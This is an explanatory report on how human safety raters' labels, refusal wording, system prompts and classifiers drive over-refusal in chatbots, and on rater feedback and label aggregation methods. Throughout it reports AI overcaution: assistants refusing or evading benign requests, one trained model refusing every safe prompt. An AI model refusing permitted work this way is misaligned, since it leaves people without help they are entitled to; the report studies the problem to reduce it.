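Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper (2022) says that the company's previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attributed this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. For the new paper's comparisons, they told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful harmless responses to evasive ones, and they suspected that this instruction lowered the older assistant's harmlessness scores relative to other models. If so, the crowdworkers' earlier preference for evasive responses came partly from Anthropic's instructions.

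OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the problem more to the instructions given to raters. It explains that when these instructions leave some cases unclear, a model may produce unwanted content in response to unsafe requests and also become too cautious with safe ones, refusing them or hedging excessively. Both explanations are plausible and come from people who had seen the data, but neither company trained a model with more tolerant raters to see whether the problem went away.

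### OpenAI's comparison of three models

A later OpenAI study provides better evidence because it compares models with and without human safety labels. Mu and colleagues sent about 6,700 conversations to raters who knew the company's policies and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each conversation, a rater generated four responses, scored them from 1 to 7, and copied or wrote an ideal response.

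The researchers compared three chatbots:

- The helpful-only model learned from ordinary feedback about helpfulness, with no safety labels.
- The human-data model used the same feedback plus the raters' safety labels, which made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.
- The rules model replaced the human safety labels with automatic checks. A language model judged whether each response had features such as an apology or a judgemental tone, and a formula converted the results into an extra reward.

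Researchers on the team then judged the models' responses without knowing which model had written them. They classified 283 prompts as ones the model should answer and 70 as ones it should refuse.

| Model | Didn't refuse prompts it should answer | Avoided unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human data | 84.7% | 100% |
| Rules | 97.0% | 97.3% |

Adding human safety labels eliminated unsafe responses in this test but increased over-refusal from about 2% to 15%. Most of the extra refusals probably came from real user prompts that a moderation filter had flagged, since the model trained with human labels refused only 4.5% of the safe *XSTest* prompts in a separate automated test.

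Signal detection theory can roughly separate a model's caution from its ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. If we count avoiding unsafe content as flagging a harmful request and over-refusal as flagging a benign one, d′, which measures that ability, is about 3.6 for the helpful-only model, 3.5 for the human-data model and 3.8 for the rules model. The criterion c, which is lower for a more cautious model, is about +0.3, −0.7 and 0, respectively. By this estimate, the human labels made the model much more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The human-data model's figures are uncertain because it gave no unsafe responses, so they depend on the standard correction for a perfect score.

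### Why the first model refused everything

Excessive refusals may come from missing data rather than from overly cautious raters. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human data refused every prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered, and the researchers traced this to a gap in the data. The published results come from their second attempt.

About as many of the raters' prompts called for a refusal as for an answer. On prompts that called for a refusal, raters gave a good refusal the top score. To learn to score refusals low on the other prompts, the reward model needed examples of low-scored refusals, but only a third of those prompts included one. The data therefore had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model scored unnecessary refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, so reinforcement learning trained the language model to refuse unnecessarily.

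Raters were instructed to collect diverse responses, but not told how many of the prompts that deserved an answer should have a refusal among their responses. To fix this, the researchers replaced one imperfect response to each of those prompts with a refusal from a list of about 50. A new model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything, and the table shows the results for this model.

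Perfectly calibrated raters could have caused the same failure without mislabeling a single response. However tolerant of risk they are, raters can't give a low score to a refusal of a harmless question if they never see one. In the example of the four lock responses, a refusal's score also depended on what raters compared it with.

The remaining gap between the human-data and rules models doesn't isolate the effect of cautious labels either, because the models differed in several ways. The rules model learned from artificially generated ideal responses, and its safety reward responded directly to each new refusal during reinforcement learning, whereas the human-data model relied on what its reward model had learned beforehand. Mu and colleagues didn't report individual raters' scores or estimate their thresholds.

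Some of their other experiments show how much over-refusal depends on the developer's choices. In medium-sized models, adding the rules to the human-data reward model reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points, even though the human labels stayed the same. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer during reinforcement learning also traded safety against over-refusal. A reward model trained on outdated safety labels produced a lot of over-refusal, though the raters who wrote those labels may have correctly applied the policy of the time.

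### How refusals are worded

Even if raters agree on which requests deserve a refusal, the wording of the refusals can affect how far the model generalises from them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned several small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the harmful requests the same, but some responses began with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" before giving an explanation, while others gave only the explanation.

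With the stock phrase, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 39% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*. With the explanation alone, it answered 71%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 49% and 75%. Moving the stock phrase from the beginning of the response to the end raised Llama's figure from 39% to 60%.

Without the stock phrase, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 6% in one test and stayed at 2% in another. Kim and Kim suggest that stock refusals teach a model to react to alarming words rather than to what the user wants, so a question about blowing up a balloon gets the same response as one about blowing up a house.

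These models learned by imitation rather than from comparisons, so the size of the effect may differ in preference training. Still, the set of refused requests was the same in every condition, so the threshold implied by the safety data was too. The large differences in over-refusal therefore did not come from differences in caution.

### What happened when 65 labels changed

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, come closer to testing the effect of preference labels, because they trained a model on the same pairs of responses with different labels. To make the labels, a language model recorded features of each prompt and response, such as whether the prompt asked for practical steps, and eight fixed rules converted these into a verdict, with no human rater involved. For example, a refusal counts as justified if the topic is sensitive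 and the user wants a specific method.

In the original version, the language model read each prompt together with one response. In 291 of 481 pairs, it interpreted the same prompt differently depending on which response came with it. The researchers then had the model interpret each prompt by itself and applied the same rules again. Of the 481 labels, 400 stayed the same, 65 reversed, and 16 dropped out because the rules no longer favoured either response.

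The researchers trained Gemma-4-12B on the remaining 465 pairs, five times with the original labels and five times with the revised ones. They used direct preference optimisation (β = 0.1), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested the resulting models on 1,319 benign prompts that look unsafe, from the OR-Bench benchmark, and on 655 toxic prompts.

| Gemma-4-12B | Refused benign prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
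|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Original labels | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| Revised labels | 40.8% | 85.0% |

Reversing 14% of the labels reduced refusals of benign prompts by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2), with no detectable change in refusals of toxic prompts. The interval reflects only the variation between training runs, and the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory. Their refusal detector searches for set phrases near the start of a response, so a response it counts as an answer may not be useful.

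The revision added votes for refusing. The published counts for each type of pair imply that at least 62 of the 65 reversed labels changed from favouring an answer to favouring a refusal. Refusals ranked above answers in about 30 of the 465 pairs under the original labels and in 90 under the revised ones. Even so, the model trained with the revised labels refused fewer benign requests than the one trained with the original labels.

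Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Lyu and Rahmani also trained Gemma on 443 of the pairs, using labels from a language model that judged them directly, without the rules. Those labels favoured a refusal in only 11 pairs, against 84 under the revised rules, yet the model trained on them refused 45.6% of benign prompts, compared with 40.5% for the model trained on the revised-rules labels.

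The panel arithmetic can't explain this result, because it treats each request separately and more votes for refusing always mean more refusals. The revised labels favoured refusals only when someone wanted practical help with a sensitive topic, and this greater consistency may have taught the model a clearer boundary. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the experiment involved one model and a few hundred pairs. Still, the result is a good reason not to predict a model's over-refusal from the overall percentage of cautious labels, since it may matter more which requests have those labels.

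### An experiment that would isolate caution

None of these studies trains separate models on the labels of cautious and tolerant raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues split labels by instruction, Mu and colleagues compared human labels with rules, and Lyu and Rahmani changed software-generated labels. The arithmetic shows how individual caution could reach a model, and the experiments show that safety data can cause over-refusal. Neither shows how much over-refusal comes from the raters' own thresholds.

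To test this directly, researchers would first estimate each rater's caution on a shared set of borderline items. They would then split the panel into a cautious half and a tolerant half, and have both compare the same responses to the same prompts. Each prompt would need at least one refusal and one answer, to avoid the problem that ruined OpenAI's first run. The researchers would train two otherwise identical models on the two sets of labels, with several training runs for each. They would train a third model on labels from an equally large random sample of the whole panel.

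The two halves should also be similar in skill. Otherwise, if the cautious half were also more careless, it might produce a worse model for reasons unrelated to its threshold. The researchers could check this by calculating d′ on items with reference labels.

The labels would probably differ greatly. If raters vary as much as Homan and colleagues estimated for DICES, the more cautious half of a panel would flag about 42% of conversations and the more tolerant half about 13%. If models trained on these two sets of labels refused benign requests equally often, developers could worry much less about individual raters. If the models' refusal rates differed, comparing them with the third model's would show whether pooling produces a rate halfway between the two or closer to the cautious model's.

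### Over-refusal in 2026

Current over-refusal rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending mostly on the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found in August that six production models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts from *XSTest*, but between 15.2% and 45.2% from *FalseReject*. Older tests such as *XSTest* have become too easy to reveal much about current models.

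Developers' own tests can also show very low refusal rates. For Claude Fable 5.1 and several earlier models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates between 0% and 0.59% on benign prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages. The models ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a deployed model. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, the rates rose to between 0.34% and 1.54%.

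At the other extreme, *RefusalBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology requests in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. The trials used only 12 prompts, with five attempts at each, so these percentages are less precise than they look. Framing the same prompts differently raised Sonnet's rate to as much as 61.7%.

Rater caution can't explain all refusals of benign prompts. All four models that Anthropic tested on its consumer site refused more benign prompts there than without a system prompt. The weights were the same, so the system prompt must have caused the increase.

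Separate filters, called classifiers, can have an even larger effect. On the difficult OR-Bench prompts, Jordan found that a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to limit false positives. The chatbot would have seemed much less cautious to users, although no rater had changed a label. To study raters' influence, researchers would therefore need to test the model without its classifiers and with a fixed system prompt.

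## Training raters and giving them feedback

A developer can try to correct raters' thresholds before they affect the data by showing them where their labels depart from the policy. Experiments with people who score essays and spoken English suggest that repeated feedback can make raters more similar in severity. But some feedback has had no effect, some raters have overcorrected, and gains can fade within months. There is much less evidence about safety labels.

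### A feedback loop for one rater

The loop could work as follows:

1. People who know the policy choose anchor items, which are items with agreed labels, and write a reason for each label. Most should be borderline, and they should cover every topic in the policy.
2. The rater labels some of the anchors, mixed into ordinary work so that they get no special care.
3. An analyst uses these labels to estimate the rater's threshold, c, and skill, d′.
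4. The rater receives a short report on where he or she flags more or less than the policy asks, with examples and reasons.
5. The rater labels new anchors with a similar mix of topics and difficulty, and the analyst checks whether c has moved to the target or past it.
6. Some weeks later, the rater labels more anchors without warning, in case the old threshold has returned.

Most of the work in giving raters feedback is writing the reasons for each score. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, proposes having raters write them. Software selects some responses, and a group of raters scores them and explains the scores during normal work. Other raters later score the same responses and immediately see a summary of the first group's scores and explanations. This saves effort, but if the first group of safety raters is too cautious, the others will learn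 to be too cautious as well, so someone responsible for the policy should approve the first group's labels.

When experts disagree on an item, it would be better for them to settle it and add their decision to the policy than to leave the item out. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, an experiment with German teachers, used only texts on which two experts agreed. The experts behind its reference scores gave a text exactly the same score only 52% to 60% of the time, depending on the scale. In safety work, leaving out disputed items would remove many of the borderline items that reveal a rater's threshold.

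The report also needs a target for c. Suppose the developer considers both kinds of error equally bad and sets the target at 0. Ana, the invented rater with a c of −0.38, flags 30% of benign items and misses 10% of violating ones. If she moved to 0 with the same skill, both figures would be 18%. On a set that is half violations, her overall error rate would fall only from 20% to 18%, because she would mostly be exchanging false flags for misses. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, she has to understand the policy better, so she needs the reasons behind the correct labels as well as her c.

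*Rater Feedback* (Sundqvist and Sandlund, 2024) provides a template for such reports that includes both the group's results and the individual rater's. The group's results show Ana how she compares with her colleagues, who may all be too cautious. It would be more useful to tell her that she flagged 12 of the 20 lock questions that the policy allows, and to show her three of them with explanations. But a percentage based on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 points, so the report shouldn't mention small gaps.

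Chance can also make feedback look effective. Suppose that raters' true values of c average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that each rater labels 50 violating and 50 benign anchors. Raters who measure −0.6 will average about −0.48 the next time, even without feedback, because their first result was partly due to chance. With only a dozen anchors of each kind, the second result would average about −0.3, and the problem would seem to have halved. A developer could measure the effect of the feedback itself by withholding the first report from a random half of the panel.

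For the later check, Mignemi and colleagues' model can estimate how well a rater discriminates at each point in a long sequence and how much each rating depends on the previous item. This would help show whether tiredness is making a rater less accurate. The model doesn't track gradual changes in severity, though, so the analyst would still need to compare c between batches.

### Experiments in which feedback helped

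Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive individual feedback on severity once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups were less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group. Raters who got feedback twice also had lower misfit than those who got it once, meaning their scores were closer to a Rasch model's predictions. Over time, the group with two rounds kept its improvement in severity, while the group with one round kept its improvement in misfit. This suggests that a lasting change in threshold may take more than one report.

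Attali's two experiments looked at raters' accuracy, not their severity. Newly trained raters who got immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses became more accurate than those who got none. A structured form listing a response's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation. A version of the form for safety ratings could list the features that matter under the policy, such as whether the user asks for a specific method, and show which ones determined the label.

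*Rater training* studied frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters to apply a common standard. Repeated practice ratings alone improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. A before-and-after comparison without a control group therefore overstates the effect of feedback, because some of the improvement comes from practice.

The training doesn't have to be long or face to face. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, 82 untrained raters judged 112 recordings of people taking an English test. The raters' backgrounds and attitudes helped explain about 20% of the variance in their scores, and the best predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker. A brief online session greatly reduced the influence of these factors among very severe and very lenient raters, at least in the short run. *Re-training writing raters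 online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) compared online and face-to-face retraining in two groups of eight raters. Both methods brought raters closer together in severity, and the online version may have worked slightly better.

However, Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues (2007) had eight raters score benchmark essays online and found that they varied considerably in how receptive they were to the training (*Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*). A panel may therefore improve on average even if the rater the developer most wanted to change does not.

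### Feedback that did little or overshot

The experiment with German teachers found no benefit from feedback. The researchers randomly divided 295 student and experienced teachers into three groups, and everyone scored ten school essays. One group saw a chart comparing its scores with the experts' after each of the first five essays, another saw a single chart of averages after the fifth, and the third saw nothing. On the last five essays, the feedback groups were no more accurate than the control group, and no closer to the experts in average strictness. The group that got feedback after each essay matched the experts' overall scores slightly less often (by about 0.15 standard deviations).

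The feedback was weak. The charts showed the teachers that they were wrong but not why, and the whole session took 36 minutes on average. The researchers note that raters in successful training programmes got feedback more than 50 times, usually with discussion. The teachers' overall scores were also, on average, neither too strict nor too lenient, so there was little severity to correct. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

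Experienced raters may be harder to change. In an experiment with 20 certified examiners for the IELTS English test, ten received a personal report with a graph showing which marking criteria they scored harshly or leniently, and the other ten received no feedback. The feedback group had 14 significant biases on particular criteria before the reports and 20 afterwards. In the group without feedback, the number rose by a similar proportion, from nine to 13.

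The examiners' overall severity also moved more with feedback, by an average of 0.71 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.45 without it. The harshest examiner in the feedback group became the third most lenient, and the third most lenient became the second harshest. The groups were small and the reports concerned single criteria, so some of this movement is probably chance. But all ten believed that the report had affected how they marked, and their comments suggest how overcorrection can happen. After learning that their marks on a criterion were severe, one examiner usually gave the higher mark when wavering between two. Such a rule can easily overcorrect, and an examiner who gets only one report won't find out whether it has.

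Training can also make a whole group overshoot. Twelve trainee IELTS examiners scored eight scripts in each of four rounds, the first before any training. The table compares their 96 scores in each round with the official scores.

| Round | Too low | Exactly right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37 | 36 | 23 |
| After group training | 14 | 48 | 34 |
| Third round | 28 | 41 | 27 |
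| Fourth round | 22 | 38 | 36 |

The trainees rated too harshly at first and too leniently after the group sessions. By the fourth round they were still lenient on balance, and most of the gain in exact matches had disappeared. They got no feedback on their scores between rounds, so they had no way to notice either problem. Very large errors did become rarer.

Other gains have lasted longer. In a study of 20 raters of spoken English in Iran, the gap between the harshest and the most lenient rater fell from 3.69 to 2.31 on the log-odds scale after two training sessions with individual feedback. Two months later it was 2.54, so about five-sixths of the narrowing remained. The study had no control group, and the raters judged different speakers each time, so the training may not explain all of the change. These results support checking raters throughout a safety project that lasts several months.

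### Calibration rounds for safety labels

Safety datasets often have a calibration round, in which raters label the same items and discuss their differences before the main labelling starts. *Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one for posts from a large Chinese social platform. Three professional raters each labelled 100 random samples per category, then resolved ambiguities with the researchers. They repeated this process until the researchers considered their agreement sufficient, which took three rounds.

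The raters also wrote rules as they worked, starting with an empty list for each category, such as fraud or gambling. When a post belonged to a category but matched no rule on its list, the rater added a rule or amended one. The next rater could then consult the list to see how raters had settled earlier cases.

After calibration, each rater worked alone on two of the six categories. Because only one person judged each post, we can't tell from the final labels whether the agreement lasted. Each post came with a preliminary label, which the rater either confirmed or rejected. A cautious rater in charge of the fraud category would presumably have confirmed more of the doubtful posts, and there were no labels from a second rater to compare against.

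*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between raters but not how calibration affected it. The raters sorted sentences from AI models' written reasoning into 16 types, such as suppressing a refusal or acknowledging a risk. Twelve candidates took a screening test that focused on easily confused types, and the researchers hired the eight who scored above 60%. Two groups of four then labelled 359 and 332 sentences independently, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. The raters and researchers met only after this labelling, to resolve disagreements and sharpen the definitions. The kappas therefore reflect the screening and the original instructions, and can't show whether the meeting improved agreement.

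The best evidence that clearer rules increase agreement is still the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which raters given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than raters given a short definition. The experiment compared separate groups, so it doesn't show how much agreement would rise if the same raters were given clearer instructions.

Worked examples may also help before any formal training. In research on scoring spoken English, Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers who hadn't yet seen the scoring rubric were already about as consistent and as similar in severity as raters in real tests usually are. Davis thinks the example responses they had may have been enough. Training then improved their agreement with one another and with established reference scores, while further experience seemed to change their scoring little. A safety team could test whether examples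 help by giving half of its new raters only the policy, and the other half the policy plus 20 labelled borderline cases.

### Agreement on the wrong threshold

Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better labels. Suppose 100 requests are spread evenly from harmless to harmful, and the policy forbids the 40 most harmful. One rater flags the top 60, another the top 40 and a third the top 20. Any two of them agree on 73% of the requests on average, and their majority vote is always right. In a calibration meeting, the cautious rater then persuades the others, perhaps because it is easy to think of a way to misuse almost anything. Now all three flag the top 60. They agree on every request, but their majority vote wrongly flags 20 that the policy allows.

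Before the meeting, the raters' errors cancelled out. After it, they all made the same error, which voting can't remove. Only labels from outside the group can reveal this error, and they should be for anchors the raters have never discussed, since raters may remember the answers to the ones they have. Error rates should also be measured separately for violating and benign anchors. If raters wrongly flag fewer benign anchors but miss more violating ones, their threshold has moved. If both error rates fall, their judgement has improved.

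Raters can also agree more because they make fewer distinctions. In an earlier experiment by Elder's group, individual feedback reduced the differences between raters of written English, but they also used a narrower range of scores. The scores then separated good writers from weak ones less well, and overall reliability got worse. Safety raters who learn that extreme scores attract criticism might also start giving everything middling scores.

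### Honest differences between raters

One objection to this training is that it teaches raters to hide what they think. A developer could lose judgments like those on the lynching conversation in DICES, which Black raters flagged about twice as often as White raters did. If the people who wrote the anchors had missed the reference and marked the reply as safe, the feedback would have taught the raters who best understood the reference to ignore it. This would look like a success in the developer's figures, because agreement would rise and the "too cautious" raters would move towards the target.

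The usual reply is that a developer with a settled policy wants raters to apply its rules, not give their own opinions. On this view, the answer a user gets shouldn't depend on who labeled similar requests, and training is meant to remove raters' personal thresholds. Similarly, a candidate's grade on a language test shouldn't depend on whether the examiner is a native speaker.

The reply is convincing only if the policy covers the case and the anchors apply it correctly. Raters are often the first to see that one of these conditions isn't met, so a feedback loop should let them dispute an anchor, and somebody should look into any anchor that one group of raters keeps "failing". It also takes almost no effort to keep the labels that raters gave before their first report, which are the only record of where they would have set the threshold themselves.

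Some specialists in language testing consider it unrealistic to make raters equally severe, so they train each rater to be consistent and adjust the scores for severity afterwards.

### From feedback to refusals

None of these experiments tested how giving raters feedback affects a chatbot trained on their labels. They show that training raters can change scores and labels, but not that it changes what a model refuses.

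A panel could become less cautious without making the model less cautious. The raters in OpenAI's comparison of three models were experienced and knew the company's policies, yet the model trained on their labels still refused too much. In Lyu and Rahmani's experiment, a model refused fewer benign requests when its training labels favoured refusal more often.

To test the effect of feedback on refusals, researchers could have two groups of raters compare the same pairs of responses twice, and give only one group feedback in between. They would then train a model on each of the four sets of labels, ideally several times. If refusals of benign requests fell by the same amount in both groups from the first set to the second, practice would be enough to explain the change. A larger fall in the feedback group would be evidence that feedback reduces over-refusal, as long as the model trained on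 that group's second set didn't also answer more harmful requests.

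## Reweighting raters and correcting their labels

After collecting labels, a developer can still change how much each rater counts or adjust the labels for each rater's caution. Most methods compare raters only with one another, so the results tend to reflect whatever risk threshold most of the panel shares. Correcting that shared threshold requires a standard from outside the panel.

### Majority vote

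Majority vote gives each item the label that most of its raters chose. It works well if raters make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't cancel out differences in threshold in the same way, because a mostly cautious panel will keep flagging the same borderline items. The majority label also doesn't record the size of the split, so a 3–2 vote looks as certain as a 5–0 vote.

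Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Of 950 test posts on which raters disagreed, 405 (43%) were split only between hateful and offensive. Raters also highlighted the words behind their choices. In 58% of the pairs who gave these posts different labels, the two raters' highlighted words overlapped by more than half. Raters often seem to have seen the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

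The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels and another on soft labels, which preserve the split (two votes to one becomes 67% and 33%). Both classifiers matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts where raters agreed and 58% of the posts where they disagreed. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since one of the three raters also disagrees with the majority label in a 2–1 split. Soft labels made the classifier less overconfident. On posts that split raters between hateful and offensive, its average confidence when it was wrong was 65%, compared with 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels.

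Reward models have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on pooled labels favoured one response about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

Majority labels can also be a poor test of a finished classifier. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, point out that missing a comment that 90% of raters would flag seems worse than missing one that 60% would, but majority labels count the two errors equally. If disagreement is legitimate, or obvious errors matter more than borderline ones, they recommend scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the results. On a request that 55% of raters consider unsafe, a refusal would then score 55% and an answer 45%, instead of the 100% and 0% they would score against the majority label.

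### Weighting or removing raters by agreement

A common refinement gives more weight to raters who usually agree with the majority. This reduces the influence of people who label at random, but also of raters whose threshold differs from the majority's.

In the earlier example of a panel with 40% cautious and 60% relaxed raters, refusals get 62% of the votes. If the panel is large, the majority nearly always prefers the refusal, so cautious raters agree with the majority about 95% of the time and relaxed raters about 40%. Weighting votes by these rates raises the refusal's share from 62% to 74%, and the Bradley–Terry gap in its favour from 0.49 to 1.03. The cautious raters gain influence because they are predictable, whether or not refusing these requests is correct under the policy.

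Removing raters who disagree too often can shift the threshold as well. In the estimates for DICES, a typical rater flags 24% of conversations, a rater one standard deviation more cautious flags 47%, and a rater one standard deviation more tolerant flags 9%. If all three rank the conversations in the same order, the cautious rater disagrees with the typical one on 23% of them and the tolerant rater on 15%. A rule that removes anyone who agrees with the typical rater less than 80% of the time would drop the cautious rater and keep the tolerant one. On a set of mostly harmful items, the rule would do the opposite.

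Filtering raters by consistency has its own bias. Ghafouri and colleagues report that their filter flipped 18.6% of harm labels, but it favoured cautious raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters by estimated severity instead, taking the most extreme 2.5% at each end. This treats harsh and lenient raters alike, and the developer can retrain the flagged raters instead of discarding their work.

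### The Dawid–Skene model

A more sophisticated method estimates what kinds of mistakes each rater makes. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for errors in patient records, where the true answer may be unknown.

With safe/unsafe labels, the model uses the same two rates as signal detection theory: H, the share of unsafe items that a rater flags, and F, the share of safe items that the rater flags. It needs no reference labels, because it estimates the rates together with the true labels:

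1. Give each item a starting probability of being unsafe, usually the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Estimate each rater's H by adding up these probabilities over the items the rater flagged, then dividing by their sum over all the items the rater labelled. Estimate F in the same way from the probabilities of being safe. The average probability over all items gives the overall share of unsafe items.
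3. Recalculate each item's probability. Start with the overall odds that an item is unsafe, then multiply by H/F for each rater who flagged the item and by (1 − H)/(1 − F) for each rater who passed it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Ana, the cautious rater in the earlier example, has an H of 90% and an F of 30%, and Ben has an H of 70% and an F of 10%. A flag from Ana multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by 3, and a flag from Ben multiplies them by 7. A pass from Ana divides the odds by 7, and a pass from Ben divides them by 3. A cautious rater's flags are less informative than a tolerant rater's, but a cautious rater's passes are more informative. If Ana flags an item and Ben passes it, the two labels cancel and the odds stay the same.

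The method can still settle on the wrong threshold, because it infers the truth from agreement between raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". In the earlier example, the policy forbids the 40 most harmful of 100 requests. Three cautious raters flag the 60 most harmful, and two raters follow the policy exactly. Starting from the vote shares, the method labels all 60 unsafe. It therefore estimates that the cautious raters never make mistakes and that the two accurate raters miss a third of the violations.

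The cause is an assumption that raters' errors are independent given the true label. Raters with similar thresholds violate this assumption because they make the same errors on the same borderline items.

Trusted labels can solve the problem if they cover enough of the disputed requests. If the developer fixes five of the 20 disputed requests as safe, the calculation still labels the other 15 unsafe. With ten fixed, it switches to the policy's threshold. Trusted labels for the other 80 requests wouldn't help, because everyone already agrees about those.

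### Correcting for severity

The Rasch model allows a more direct correction. It sets the log-odds of a flag equal to the item's harm plus the rater's caution, so subtracting the caution gives the harm. Suppose three of four raters flag an item. The raw log-odds are ln(3/1), or 1.10. If all four raters have a caution of +1, the item's harm is 1.10 − 1 = 0.10. If all four have a caution of −1, it is 1.10 + 1 = 2.10.

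| Caution of the four raters | Estimated harm | Chance that an average rater would flag the item |
|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Two +1, two −1 | 1.35 | 79% |
| All −1 | 2.10 | 89% |

The same three votes can therefore indicate a borderline item or a clearly harmful one. For the mixed panel, the estimate is the level of harm at which the model expects exactly three flags. This estimate doesn't depend on which of the four raters passed the item, whereas in the Dawid–Skene model it would.

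Four votes are little evidence about one item. Even if the raters' caution were known exactly, an estimate of harm from a 3–1 split would have a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the correction of 1. With 100 raters and the same proportion of flags, the standard error would be about 0.23. The correction is therefore more useful in small panels for averages over many items than for deciding individual labels.

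The correction also assumes that the average rater is right, because zero on the scale is usually set at the panel's average caution. A developer can avoid this assumption by having a policy expert label some of the same items and estimating the expert's caution on the same scale. If the expert's caution is −0.5, the expert would flag the item with a harm of 0.10 about 40% of the time and the item with a harm of 2.10 about 83% of the time. The policy therefore probably allows the first item, even though an average rater would flag it slightly more than half the time.

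If raters were asked for their own views, correcting their labels to the average means choosing the average opinion of the people the developer happened to recruit.

Correcting by a single severity figure also doesn't fix the labels of a rater who is strict about weapons and equally lenient about drugs, because the two tendencies may average out to zero.

### Adjusted scores for OpenAI's summaries

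Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested severity correction on data that OpenAI had collected to evaluate the quality, not the safety, of news article summaries. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 articles, scoring coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources. Most were language models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another copied each article's first three sentences.

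Agreement between raters was poor to moderate. The researchers measured it on 371 summaries scored by at least two raters, using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. These values are low partly because raters often gave the top score. Two raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time.

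Most raters had severity estimates near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Individual raters' severity also varied depending on which system had written the summaries.

The researchers then ranked the systems in three ways. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, followed by a model trained to imitate news summaries and then a model trained with human feedback. A statistical model without rater terms moved the human-feedback model to second. When the researchers adjusted for raters' severity and use of the scale, this model and a smaller one trained with human feedback ranked above all the other systems, including the human-written summaries. T5 and the imitation-trained model came next. The larger human-feedback model seems to have risen because its raters, including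 Rater 10, had scored it severely and avoided the ends of the scale.

This shows that the choice of adjustment can change which system looks best, but not that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, since the study had no independent measure of quality to check it against. There is also some doubt about the size of the change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a generally harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Separate fits are comparable only if their zero points are aligned, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers aligned them. They call the results a proof of concept.

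### Raters who labelled different items

Correcting for rater severity can make labels worse if raters labelled different items. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students label prompts on which automatic classifiers were uncertain, with predicted probabilities of harm between 35% and 65%. They divided this range into six equal slices and gave each student the prompts from one slice.

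The design covers the uncertain range evenly, as intended, but it confounds differences between raters with differences between prompts. If the student with the top slice flagged 60% of prompts and the student with the bottom slice flagged 40%, an analyst who assumed the slices were equally harmful would rate the first student as more cautious by 0.81 on the log-odds scale. Correcting for that gap would then remove what may be a real difference between the prompts.

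More than one student labeled 225 of the 1,275 prompts. On these, the students agreed moderately about which were safe or harmful, with a kappa of 0.55. Random assignment would have avoided most of the problem, because random batches of about 320 prompts are likely to be similarly harmful on average.

### Reweighting raters during training

Some researchers build rater reliability into the training of the model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each rater a reliability η, the probability that one of the rater's choices is correct. If the model being trained currently gives the rater's choice a probability p of being the better response, the estimated probability that the label is correct is

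w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

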